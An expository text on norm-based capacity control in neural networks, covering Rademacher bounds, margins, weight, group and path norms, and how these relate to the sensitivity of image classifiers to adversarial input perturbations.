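# Norm-based capacity control in neural networks and its relation to adversarial sensitivity

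## Capacity, margins and small changes to the input

Norm-based capacity control limits what a neural network can fit by limiting the size of its weights, regardless of how many there are. A norm is a single number that measures the size of a list of numbers, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares. Learning theorists turned to norms because very large networks often make few errors on new data, which theories based on counting weights could not explain. The same norms also limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, so they are relevant to adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier misclassifies them.

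### Networks, errors and margins

A feedforward network passes an input through a sequence of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the result. The usual activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the notation of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, a network with d layers computes

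f(x) = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ(… σ(W_1 x))),

where each row of a matrix W_i holds the incoming weights of one unit and σ applies the ReLU to every coordinate. The number of layers is the depth, and the number of units in a layer is the width. For any positive c, max(0, cz) equals c·max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Because of this rescaling symmetry, one and the same function has many sets of weights of very different sizes, and any measure built on weight size has to deal with that.

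Training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. Test error is the share it misclassifies among examples held back from training, and it estimates the error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error.

A classifier usually computes one score per class and picks the highest. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a single score f(x) is enough, and the margin is y·f(x). Raw margins mean little by themselves because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Dividing the margin by a norm of the weights gives the normalised margin, which does not depend on the scale of the output.

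Capacity is the richness of a whole class of functions, and a common measure of it is Rademacher complexity. Take the m training inputs, throw away their labels and toss a fair coin for each, giving random signs s_1, …, s_m equal to +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with the coin tosses, and average over all tosses:

Rad(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ s_i f(x_i) ].

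A single fixed function scores zero, since it cannot follow the coins. A class that can reproduce every labelling with outputs of ±1 scores 1. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, state the standard result that turns this number into a guarantee. Fix a margin ρ > 0 and a small probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in the class satisfies

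error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most ρ) + (2/ρ)·Rad(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04. The remaining task is to find a class that contains the trained network and has a small enough Rademacher complexity.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The older measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Neyshabur and colleagues note that for networks whose units output only on or off, it equals the number of weights up to logarithmic factors. By this measure, a network needs at least as many training examples as weights before it should be trusted on new data.

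Large networks routinely break this rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). Without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights), it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again, training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about chance level. The gap between training and test accuracy rose from about 14 percentage points to about 90, although the architecture, number of parameters and optimiser were the same.

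Parameter count also does not rank different architectures by test accuracy. A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units had 1,735,178 parameters, about 5% more than the Inception model, and also fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 52.39%. A network can fit arbitrary labels with far fewer parameters. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n parameters that can produce any labelling of m points in n dimensions, which comes to 103,072 parameters for 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

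The experiment poses the same problem for Rademacher complexity if the class F contains every function the architecture can compute. Such a class fits the coin tosses almost perfectly, so its complexity is close to 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise concludes that deep networks generalise well on natural data without having a simple model class, even in an effective sense. Explicit regularisation does not solve the problem either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the Inception model's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and several architectures fitted random labels even with weight decay, although AlexNet, an older image network, did not.

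A useful measure of capacity must depend on the learned weights, because these differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, even though the two share an architecture.

### Bartlett's proposal

The proposal to measure the weights is much older than these experiments. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, considered two-layer networks of sigmoid units, whose activation is bounded and smooth. He supposed that the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to at most A. With n input coordinates and m training examples, the probability of misclassifying a new example is then at most an error estimate from the training set plus

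A³ √((log n)/m),

ignoring factors logarithmic in A and m. The number of hidden units does not appear. Doubling it costs nothing as long as A stays fixed, while doubling A multiplies the term by eight.

Bartlett's argument depends on an error estimate that counts an example as a failure if the output has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. Training by squared error pushes outputs towards the targets ±1, so a well-trained network is, in his phrase, "distinctly correct" on most training examples. The matching measure of capacity is the fat-shattering dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class of networks can label in every way with a clearance of at least γ. Two-layer networks with unlimited units and bounded weights can have infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension at every γ, because they can label large enough sets in every way only if some outputs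 fall within γ of the threshold.

*For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, the conference version of the work, extends the result to ℓ layers by replacing A³ with (cA) to the power ℓ(ℓ+1)/2, for some constant c. The exponent is 3 for two layers and 15 for five, so the bound grows quickly with depth. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which halts training before the weights grow large. Small weights also keep a sigmoid in the middle of its range, where it is nearly straight, so the network behaves much like a linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and they doubted that the extensions to other norms available in 2016 explained their results.

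Bartlett remarks in his 1998 paper that the same proof technique gives error bounds for classifiers whose decision boundaries lie far from the training examples. This distance also matters for adversarial sensitivity, because an attacker has to move an input across the boundary to change its classification.

### Perturbations and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker makes to the input to cause the classifier to err. Its size, measured in a stated norm, is at most a stated limit ε. Common norms are ℓ2 (ordinary Euclidean length), ℓ1 (the sum of absolute values) and ℓ∞ (the largest absolute value of any coordinate). An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 on an image can therefore change every pixel by up to 0.1.

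The definition assumes that the true class stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that when the true classes also follow a linear rule, an adversarial example exists if the input has a larger margin under the true rule than under the classifier.

Adversarial sensitivity is how much the worst perturbation of a given size can change the score or the prediction. Experiments usually report robust accuracy, which is the accuracy under a particular attack of a given size. This is an upper estimate of accuracy under the worst perturbation, because a stronger attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no perturbation of the stated size changes the prediction.

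Such proofs often use a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. The global constant covers all inputs and the local constant covers only those near a given input, so the local constant is never larger. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation smaller than margin/L can change the prediction. When lengths are Euclidean, a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

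### The linear classifier

For a linear score f(x) = w·x, both capacity and sensitivity have short derivations. Take first all weight vectors with ℓ2 norm at most B, and inputs with ℓ2 norm at most R. Once the coins have fixed the signs, the best w points along the vector Σ s_i x_i and uses its full length B, so

Rad = (B/m)·E‖Σ s_i x_i‖₂ ≤ (B/m)·√(Σ‖x_i‖₂²) ≤ BR/√m.

The middle step replaces the average length with the root of the average squared length. In that square, every cross term s_i s_j x_i·x_j averages to zero because the coins are independent. The resulting bound does not depend on the input dimension, and with B = 10, R = 1 and m = 10,000 it is 0.1. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which for inputs of length exactly R is BR/√(2m), or 0.071 here, so the upper bound is too large by at most a factor of √2.

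Now hold w fixed and let an attacker move x. The most that a perturbation of size ε can take from the margin is ε times the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. That largest value is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, give the resulting formula for any ℓr attack:

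worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_*.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the largest reduction in margin from a perturbation of size ε equals ε times the dual norm of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. An ℓ2 attacker moves x straight towards the boundary and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every coordinate by ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁.

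The distance from x to the boundary is therefore the margin divided by ‖w‖_*, a normalised margin. With a margin of 1 and an ℓ2 weight norm of 10, the boundary is a Euclidean distance of 0.1 away. The same ratio appears in the generalisation bound, whose capacity term is 2BR/(ρ√m). If r = ρ/B is the distance to the boundary at margin ρ, this term equals 2R/(r√m), which is 0.2 for r = 0.1 and the values of R and m above. Moving the boundary further from the examples therefore improves both the guarantee on new data and the resistance to attack.

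Work on support vector machines, linear classifiers trained to combine large margins with small weights, established the connection before anyone studied adversarial examples in deep networks. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proves that training against worst-case disturbances of the data is equivalent to training with a norm penalty. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) explains how the norm that limits the disturbance determines the norm in the penalty. For example, an ℓ2 limit on the total disturbance over the training set gives the standard support vector machine, with its ℓ2 penalty. For linearly separable data, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that the most robust linear classifier is the one with the smallest dual norm at a fixed margin. The margin must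 be fixed because shrinking all the weights tenfold also shrinks the margin tenfold, which leaves the classifier no harder to attack.

### Same capacity bound, different sensitivity

The capacity bound and the attack formula can use different norms of the weights. Suppose two weight vectors for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 784 weights, have the same ℓ2 norm.

| Weights | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Score shift, ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | Score shift, ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
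|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of 0.01 | 0.28 | 7.84 | 0.028 | 0.784 |
| One weight of 0.28, the rest zero | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Both weight vectors have the same ℓ2 capacity bound and the same response to an ℓ2 attack, but the evenly spread weights are 28 times as sensitive to the ℓ∞ attack. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8, and with evenly spread weights all of these small changes add up in the output.

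Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average magnitude a, an ℓ∞ attack moves the score by εan, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no single input changes by more than ε. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

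To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, one could limit the ℓ1 norm instead, which also controls capacity. For weights with ℓ1 norm at most W and input coordinates no larger than 1, the bound of Awasthi and colleagues gives a Rademacher complexity of at most W√(2 log(2n)/m), which depends on the dimension n only through a logarithm. With m = 10,000, this bound is about 0.30 for the spread-out weights and 0.011 for the single weight, whereas the ℓ2 bound, with R = 28, is 0.078 for both. Which norm gives the better capacity bound therefore depends on how spread out the weights are, while the norm that measures sensitivity depends only on the attack.

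Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are close to linear in practice. Their fast gradient sign method treats the network's loss as linear around the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.25, it produced an 89.4% error rate on handwritten digits in a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The attack's success does not prove the explanation, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) worked out exactly how trained networks behave along lines in input space. The original inputs and their adversarial versions lay in different linear pieces of the function, and the path between them crossed significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction, so the formula y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_* cannot simply carry over with the gradient in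 place of w.

A deep network has many weight matrices, and the rescaling symmetry means their sizes can change without changing the function. Norms give upper bounds on the network's capacity and Lipschitz constant, whereas the linear case has an exact formula for the attack. Does a norm that keeps a deep network's capacity small still keep its worst-case response small relative to the margins that training achieves?

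## Weight norms and the path norm

A network with several layers has several weight matrices, and there are many ways to turn their sizes into one number. A small network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show how the main measures differ:

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁).

The hidden units are A = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁). The matrix W₁ has rows (3, 4) and (1, 0), which are the incoming weights of A and B. The matrix W₂ has a single row (1, −2), which contains the weights from A and B to the output.

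### Measuring whole layers

The simplest measure is the sum of the squares of all weights, which weight decay penalises during training. Here it is 9 + 16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 31. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, about 5.10 for W₁ and 2.24 for W₂. Both measures treat every weight alike, so a large weight counts in full even if it leads to a unit that has no effect on the output.

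The operator norm of a matrix is its Lipschitz constant when inputs and outputs are both measured in a stated norm. For Euclidean length this is the spectral norm, which is about 5.04 for W₁. That is close to the Frobenius norm because W₁ stretches vectors almost entirely in one direction. The two norms differ much more for the 100 by 100 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1 because it leaves every vector unchanged, but whose Frobenius norm is 10.

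The ℓ∞ operator norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights. For inputs between −1 and 1, the weighted sum of A can reach 3 + 4 = 7 and that of B can reach 1, so the ℓ∞ operator norm of W₁ is 7. For W₂ it is 1 + 2 = 3.

As with spectral norms, the product of the layers' ℓ∞ operator norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. The product is 21 for the ℓ∞ norm and about 11.3 for the spectral norm. These products ignore how the weights in one layer combine with those in the next. The bound of 21 would be exact if both hidden units could reach 7, but B, which has the larger outgoing weight, never exceeds 1 on such inputs.

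### Group norms

Neyshabur and colleagues put many of these measures into one family, the group norms. A group norm takes the p-norm of each unit's incoming weights and then combines the results over all units with a q-norm:

μ_{p,q}(w) = ( Σ_v ( Σ_u |w(u→v)|^p )^{q/p} )^{1/q}.

Here w(u→v) is the weight from unit u to unit v. With p = q = 2, the group norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, or √31 ≈ 5.57 in the example. With p = q = 1, it is the sum of all absolute weights, 11. With q = ∞, it is the largest incoming ℓp norm of any unit, called the per-unit norm. The incoming ℓ1 norms of A, B and the output are 7, 1 and 3, so the per-unit ℓ1 norm is 7. The per-unit ℓ2 norm is 5.

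A per-unit norm does not depend on the number of units. Adding a thousand copies of A would leave it at 7, while the sum of squares would grow with every copy. Whether such a norm can still limit capacity in a very wide network depends on p and the depth. The capacity theorems of Neyshabur and colleagues establish which values of p and q work.

One can also multiply the group norms of the individual layers. For p = 1 and q = ∞, this per-unit product is 7 × 3 = 21, which equals the product of the ℓ∞ operator norms.

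### The path norm

A path runs from one input through one unit per layer to the output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The example has four paths. Those through A have the values 3 and 4, and those through B have the values −2 and 0. The ℓ1 path norm adds the absolute values:

|3| + |4| + |−2| + |0| = 9.

The ℓ2 version is the square root of the sum of squares, √29 ≈ 5.39.

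Neyshabur and colleagues motivate the path norm by arguing that a unit's incoming weights hardly matter if no path with a large weight leads out of it. Suppose the example had a third hidden unit with an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0. The function would not change and the path norm would still be 9, but the product of ℓ∞ operator norms would rise to 300 and the sum of squares to 10,031. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) point out in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* that the product can be arbitrarily large even when the path norm is zero.

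The output of a ReLU network without biases (constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum) is the sum, over all active paths, of the path's value times the input coordinate where the path starts. A path is active if every hidden unit on it has a positive output. At x = (1, 1), A and B are active, and f = 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. At x = (−1, 1), only A is active, and f = −3 + 4 = 1.

Within a region where the same units stay active, the slope of f is therefore a sum of path values, so the path norm limits how steep f can be. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most 9ε. This bound is loose because the path norm adds the absolute values of all paths, whether or not their units are active. Where A and B are both active, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3 − 2 = 1, but the path norm includes 3 + 2 = 5. The function is steepest where only A is active, and there the output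 changes by at most 7ε.

### Computing it in one pass

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has ten million paths but only 21,000 weights. To compute the norm without listing every path, one can replace each weight with its absolute value, feed in an input of all ones and add up the outputs.

In the example, the hidden units then equal 3 + 4 = 7 and 1 + 0 = 1, and the output is 1·7 + 2·1 = 9. The method works because nothing in this pass is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the output expands into the sum over all paths. Biswas (2024), in *Hidden Synergy*, writes the same calculation as a matrix product, 1ᵀ|W_d|…|W₁|1, where the bars denote absolute values and 1 is a vector of ones. The ℓ2 path norm uses the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values and takes the square root of the output,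 which gives √(1·25 + 4·1) = √29.

Some common components need care:

- **Max-pooling.** A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs. In the all-ones pass it would keep one contribution and drop the others, although the path norm has to include every path. Gonon and colleagues show that the simple formula fails as soon as a network has one such unit, and that replacing the maximum with a sum before the pass repairs it.
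- **Biases.** Biswas treats a bias as a weight from an extra unit that does not depend on the input. Its paths can be left out of a bound on sensitivity to the input, since nothing that happens to the input travels along them. They do count towards the size of the output.

The calculation is fast. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, measured 15 milliseconds on one graphics processor for ResNet-18, an image network with about 12 million weights. But computing the full list of path values remains a problem for large networks, according to *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026).

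### Rescaling the same function

Now multiply the incoming weights of A by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. This gives

f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(30x₁ + 40x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁),

which is the same function, by the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Each path through A picks up one factor of 10 and one factor of 1/10, so its value does not change. The table compares these weights with the original ones, and with a third version in which A and B each have incoming weights of ℓ1 norm 1.

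| Measure | Original weights | A rescaled by 10 | Incoming ℓ1 norms set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 31 | about 2,505 | about 54.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 11.3 | about 100.1 | about 8.1 |
| Product of ℓ∞ operator norms | 21 | 147 | 9 |
| ℓ1 path norm | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only the path norm stays constant across the columns. By sum of squares, one of the first two networks is about 80 times as complex as the other, although both give the same output for every input. The rescaling in the third column lowers both products but raises the sum of squares, so no single rescaling is best for every measure.

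Gradient descent is not invariant to this rescaling either, so a single step can turn two networks that compute the same function into networks that compute very different ones. Suppose we take one gradient step with step size 0.01 to raise f at the input (1, 1), where f starts at 5 in both versions. With the original weights, the outgoing weight of A rises from 1 to 1.07 and f rises to about 5.6. With the rescaled weights, A outputs 70, so its outgoing weight rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and f rises to about 54.

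Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) observed this in *Path-SGD* on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, once from ordinary random weights and once from a randomly rescaled copy of them. Stochastic gradient descent did far worse from the rescaled copy. They responded with an update rule that respects the symmetry. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) instead looks for a favourable rescaling before training begins.

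### The path norm as the smallest per-unit product

Taking the smallest value of a scale-dependent measure over all rescalings under the symmetry removes its dependence on scaling. For the per-unit ℓ1 product, this smallest value is the path norm.

The argument has two steps, and the first shows that the product is never smaller than the path norm. In the all-ones pass, the hidden values were 7 and 1. Replacing both with the larger one turns 1·7 + 2·1 = 9 into 1·7 + 2·7 = 21, which is the product. In a deeper network, the same replacement happens at every layer and never decreases the result.

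The second step finds a rescaling that closes the gap. It divides each hidden unit's incoming weights by their ℓ1 norm and multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by the same number, starting with the layer nearest the input. (A unit whose incoming weights are all zero can be removed.) In the example, A gets the incoming weights 3/7 and 4/7 and the outgoing weight 7, while B stays as it is. Every hidden unit now has the value 1 in the all-ones pass, so replacing each value with the largest changes nothing. The product is 1 × (7 + 2) = 9.

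Neyshabur and colleagues state the result for functions and for every p ≥ 1. Among all weights that make a layered network of given depth and width compute a given function, the smallest ℓp path norm equals the smallest product of per-unit ℓp norms. *Path-SGD* gives a version for a single set of weights, where the path norm of a network with d layers equals the smallest per-unit norm achievable by rescaling, raised to the power d. In the example, rescaling can give A, B and the output an incoming ℓ1 norm of 3 each, and the path norm is 3² = 9.

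The theorem applies to networks with one output. For networks with several, Gonon and colleagues use the largest of the outputs' path norms, which is again at most the per-unit product and equals it after a suitable rescaling. The equality can fail for a fixed network with skip connections, which bypass layers, because its paths differ in length. Neyshabur and colleagues recover the equality by minimising the path norm over all networks up to a given depth.

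Since the two measures agree at their minimum, limiting the per-unit product allows the same functions in a layered network as limiting the path norm. The measures can still differ greatly for a particular trained network. The path norm is then the better one to compute, because it gives the smallest product without a search for the best rescaling.

### What weight decay penalises in two layers

The same idea explains weight decay in a network with one hidden layer. Let u_j be the incoming weight vector of hidden unit j and v_j its outgoing weight. The unit contributes ‖u_j‖₂² + v_j² to the sum of squares. Rescaling can change the two terms but not the product ‖u_j‖₂·|v_j|, and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

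‖u_j‖₂² + v_j² ≥ 2‖u_j‖₂·|v_j|,

with equality when ‖u_j‖₂ = |v_j|. For A the smallest possible contribution is 2·5·1 = 10 and for B it is 2·1·2 = 4, so rescaling can bring the sum of squares down from 31 to 14.

Alternatively, one can rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have Euclidean length 1. The whole product then sits in the outgoing weight, and the example becomes

f(x) = 5·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁).

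The output weights have ℓ1 norm 7, half of 14. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that, in general, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a two-layer network can compute a function is twice the smallest ℓ1 norm its output weights can have when every hidden unit has unit-length incoming weights.

In a two-layer network, weight decay's ℓ2 penalty on every weight amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on whole hidden units. ℓ1 penalties tend to set many coefficients to zero, so weight decay favours functions that need few distinct units. Rescalings that preserve the network's function also preserve the loss, so any weights that minimise the loss plus weight decay must already have the smallest sum of squares among those rescalings. Training therefore needs no separate step to balance the weights.

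The result also shows that two-layer weight decay is close to the path norm. For each hidden unit, both multiply the size of the outgoing weight by a norm of the incoming weights, then sum over the units. Weight decay uses the ℓ2 norm, which gives 5 + 2 = 7, and the ℓ1 path norm uses the ℓ1 norm, which gives 7 + 2 = 9.

### No reward for sharing units

In a deep network, one hidden unit can serve many units in later layers. An edge detector in an image network, for example, can help recognise many objects. Neyshabur and colleagues show that path regularisation does not encourage this sharing. If width is unlimited, a network in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit can attain the smallest path norm for any function. The connections above the inputs then form a tree.

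We build the tree by giving each hidden unit one copy for every outgoing connection, with the same incoming weights. Each path in the original network then corresponds to exactly one path in the tree, with the same value. Suppose A feeds two units in the next layer, with a weight of 1 to each. The absolute values of the paths through A to those units sum to 7 + 7 = 14, whether the two units share A or each have a copy.

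The sum of squared weights does depend on sharing. It is 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 for the shared unit and 52 for the two copies, or about 14.1 and 20 after the best rescaling of each. Weight decay therefore penalises the shared version less, while the path norm is the same for both. Neyshabur and colleagues regard the path norm's insensitivity to sharing as a shortcoming, since reusable features are much of the reason for using deep networks. The per-unit norms have the same shortcoming because they are equivalent to the path norm at their minimum.

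### Basis paths

The values of different paths are not independent, which led Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, to propose a measure that uses only some of them. Their illustration is a single hidden unit with three inputs and two outputs. If v_ij is the value of the path from input i to output j, then

v₂₂ = v₁₂·v₂₁ / v₁₁,

and a similar formula gives v₃₂. Four of the six paths therefore determine the other two. Such a set of independent paths is a basis.

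The path v₁₁ appears in the denominator, so a very small value is as much of a problem as a very large one. For instance, with v₁₂ = v₂₁ = 1 and v₁₁ = 0.01, v₂₂ is 100. The basis-path norm therefore takes |log|v|| for basis paths that appear in denominators and |v| for the others, and returns the largest of these numbers.

In experiments with networks of different widths and depths and with partly random labels, Zheng and colleagues found that a bound based on this norm followed the generalisation gap more consistently than the path norm did, especially in larger networks. Their proof takes an existing bound in terms of the ℓ2 path norm and replaces that norm with an upper estimate computed from the basis paths. The new bound is therefore at least as large as the original for any given network, but it is better at ranking networks by their generalisation gap.

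### The Fisher-Rao norm

Rescaling does not change the path norm, but other changes to the weights that preserve the function can. For example, writing −2·ReLU(x₁) as −3·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁), with two hidden units instead of one, raises the path norm from 9 to 11. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define the Fisher-Rao norm, which avoids this problem. To compute it, one multiplies each weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, adds up the products, squares the sum, averages over the data and takes the square root.

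For ReLU networks without biases this has a simple form. If one multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to it, the sum over any one layer is f(x). At the input (1, 1), the first layer of the example gives 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 and the second gives 7 − 2 = 5. With d layers the total is d·f(x), and so

(Fisher-Rao norm)² = d²·E[ (f(x)·∂ℓ/∂f)² ],

where ℓ is the loss and E the average over the data. Nothing on the right depends on the weights except through f, so two networks with the same depth and the same function have the same value. For the loss |f(x) − y|, the norm is just d times the root mean square of the output. Despite its name it is not a true norm, because it violates the triangle inequality.

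Liang and colleagues prove that, for this loss, the Fisher-Rao norm divided by d is at most the spectral, group or path norm, each multiplied by a suitable factor for the size of the data. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher-Rao norm was 22.68 after training on the true labels and 35.98 after training on random ones. The product of spectral norms separated the two cases about equally well, at 136.67 and 205.56.

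The Fisher-Rao norm depends only on outputs and losses at the data points, so it does not limit how steeply the function can change between them. Two functions that agree on the data have the same norm even if one changes sharply near every example. The norm is therefore a poor candidate for bounding adversarial sensitivity.

### Path-metrics

All the measures so far describe one set of weights. A path-metric compares two, by listing the path values of both networks and adding up the absolute differences. Gonon and colleagues proved in 2024 that if no weight changes sign between the two networks, then at any input x

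change in output ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) × (ℓ1 path-metric).

If the network has several outputs, the change is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in each output. The bound covers changes to the weights with the input held fixed, so it does not guarantee robustness to adversarial perturbations of the input. It is useful for pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, and for rounding weights to fewer digits. Both can be done without flipping the sign of any weight, a condition essential to the theorem.

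Setting the weight of 4 in the example to zero changes the path values from (3, 4, −2, 0) to (3, 0, −2, 0), a distance of 4. For inputs between −1 and 1, the output therefore changes by at most 4, and at (0, 1) it changes by exactly 4. Pruning never increases the absolute value of a path, so the path-metric here is the difference between two path norms, 9 − 5 = 4, and can be computed with only two forward passes.

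Pruning usually removes the smallest weights, but rescaling can make an important weight small. When A is rescaled by 10 in the example, the smallest non-zero weight is its outgoing weight of 0.1. Removing that weight deletes A entirely, along with paths that account for 7 of the total 9. Ranking weights by the paths that run through them gives the same order for every rescaling, and ranks the outgoing weight of A as the most important in the network.

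Gonon and colleagues compared path-based pruning with pruning by weight size on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After removing between 10% and 80% of the weights and retraining, they got the same test accuracy with both methods. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the path-based method still chose the same weights, while pruning by size chose different ones and lost much accuracy.

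## Generalisation bounds derived from norms

The class of linear classifiers with weight norm at most B has Rademacher complexity at most BR/√m on m inputs of length at most R. In a deep network, each layer can magnify the previous layer's output, so the corresponding bounds replace B with a product of layer norms. They also contain extra factors for width and depth, and most progress since 2015 has come from shrinking those factors.

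Unless stated otherwise, the training examples and the new data are drawn independently from the same distribution, the m training inputs have Euclidean length at most R, and the network has d layers of at most h ReLU units each.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur and colleagues consider networks in which the product of the layers' group norms is at most M. They bound the complexity of networks with d layers by that of networks with d − 1 layers, and repeat this step until only a linear classifier remains. Each step removes the top layer's weights, then all but one of the hidden units below them, and then that unit's ReLU.

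Maximising over the top weights eliminates them, as in the linear case. Let z(x) be the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer. For fixed random signs s_i, the maximum of Σ s_i w·z(x_i) over top weights w of ℓp norm c is c times the dual norm, ℓp*, of Σ s_i z(x_i), where 1/p + 1/p* = 1.

This vector has one coordinate per hidden unit, and its norm can be larger than any single coordinate if several units follow the coins equally well. The size of the gain depends on how the group norm shares out the weights:

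- With a per-unit ℓ2 limit (p = 2, q = ∞), all h units can use their full allowance at once. If they all copy the best unit, the vector has h equal coordinates and its Euclidean length is √h times one of them.
- With a limit on the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2), the units share one allowance. Each of h copies gets only 1/√h of it, which cancels the gain.
- With a per-unit ℓ1 limit (p = 1, q = ∞), the dual norm is ℓ∞, which picks out the largest coordinate, so copies gain nothing.

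In general the gain is h to the power 1 − 1/p − 1/q, or 1 if that exponent is negative.

The remaining quantity is |Σ s_i ReLU(g(x_i))|, where g is a network with d − 1 layers. The absolute value is there because the weight above the unit can have either sign. By the contraction lemma, applying a function with Lipschitz constant 1 to every output does not raise the Rademacher complexity, but this holds only without the absolute value. With the absolute value, we have to add the best positive correlation and the best negative one. These have the same average because the random signs s_i are symmetric, so each round multiplies the bound by 2.

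After d − 1 rounds the bound is

Rad ≤ M · (2·h^[1 − 1/p − 1/q]₊)^(d−1) · Rad(linear classifiers with ℓp norm 1),

where [ ]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. Width drops out if 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1. The sum of absolute weights, the sum of squares and the per-unit ℓ1 norm all meet this condition. The per-unit ℓ2 norm does not, and at width 100 and depth 10 its width factor is a billion.

Limiting the per-unit ℓ1 product allows the same functions as limiting the ℓ1 path norm, so the theorem covers the path norm too. For a network of depth d with path norm at most φ, and n input coordinates no larger than 1 in absolute value,

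Rad ≤ √(4^(d−1) · φ² · 4 log(2n) / m).

This version also applies to networks with skip connections. At depth 10, the factor 4⁹ under the root multiplies the bound by 512. With φ = 1 and 50,000 images of 3,072 coordinates, the bound is about 13.5, compared with 0.026 without that factor. The outputs of such a network never exceed 1, so neither can its Rademacher complexity, and a bound of 13.5 is useless. Offsetting the factor would take 262,144 times as many examples.

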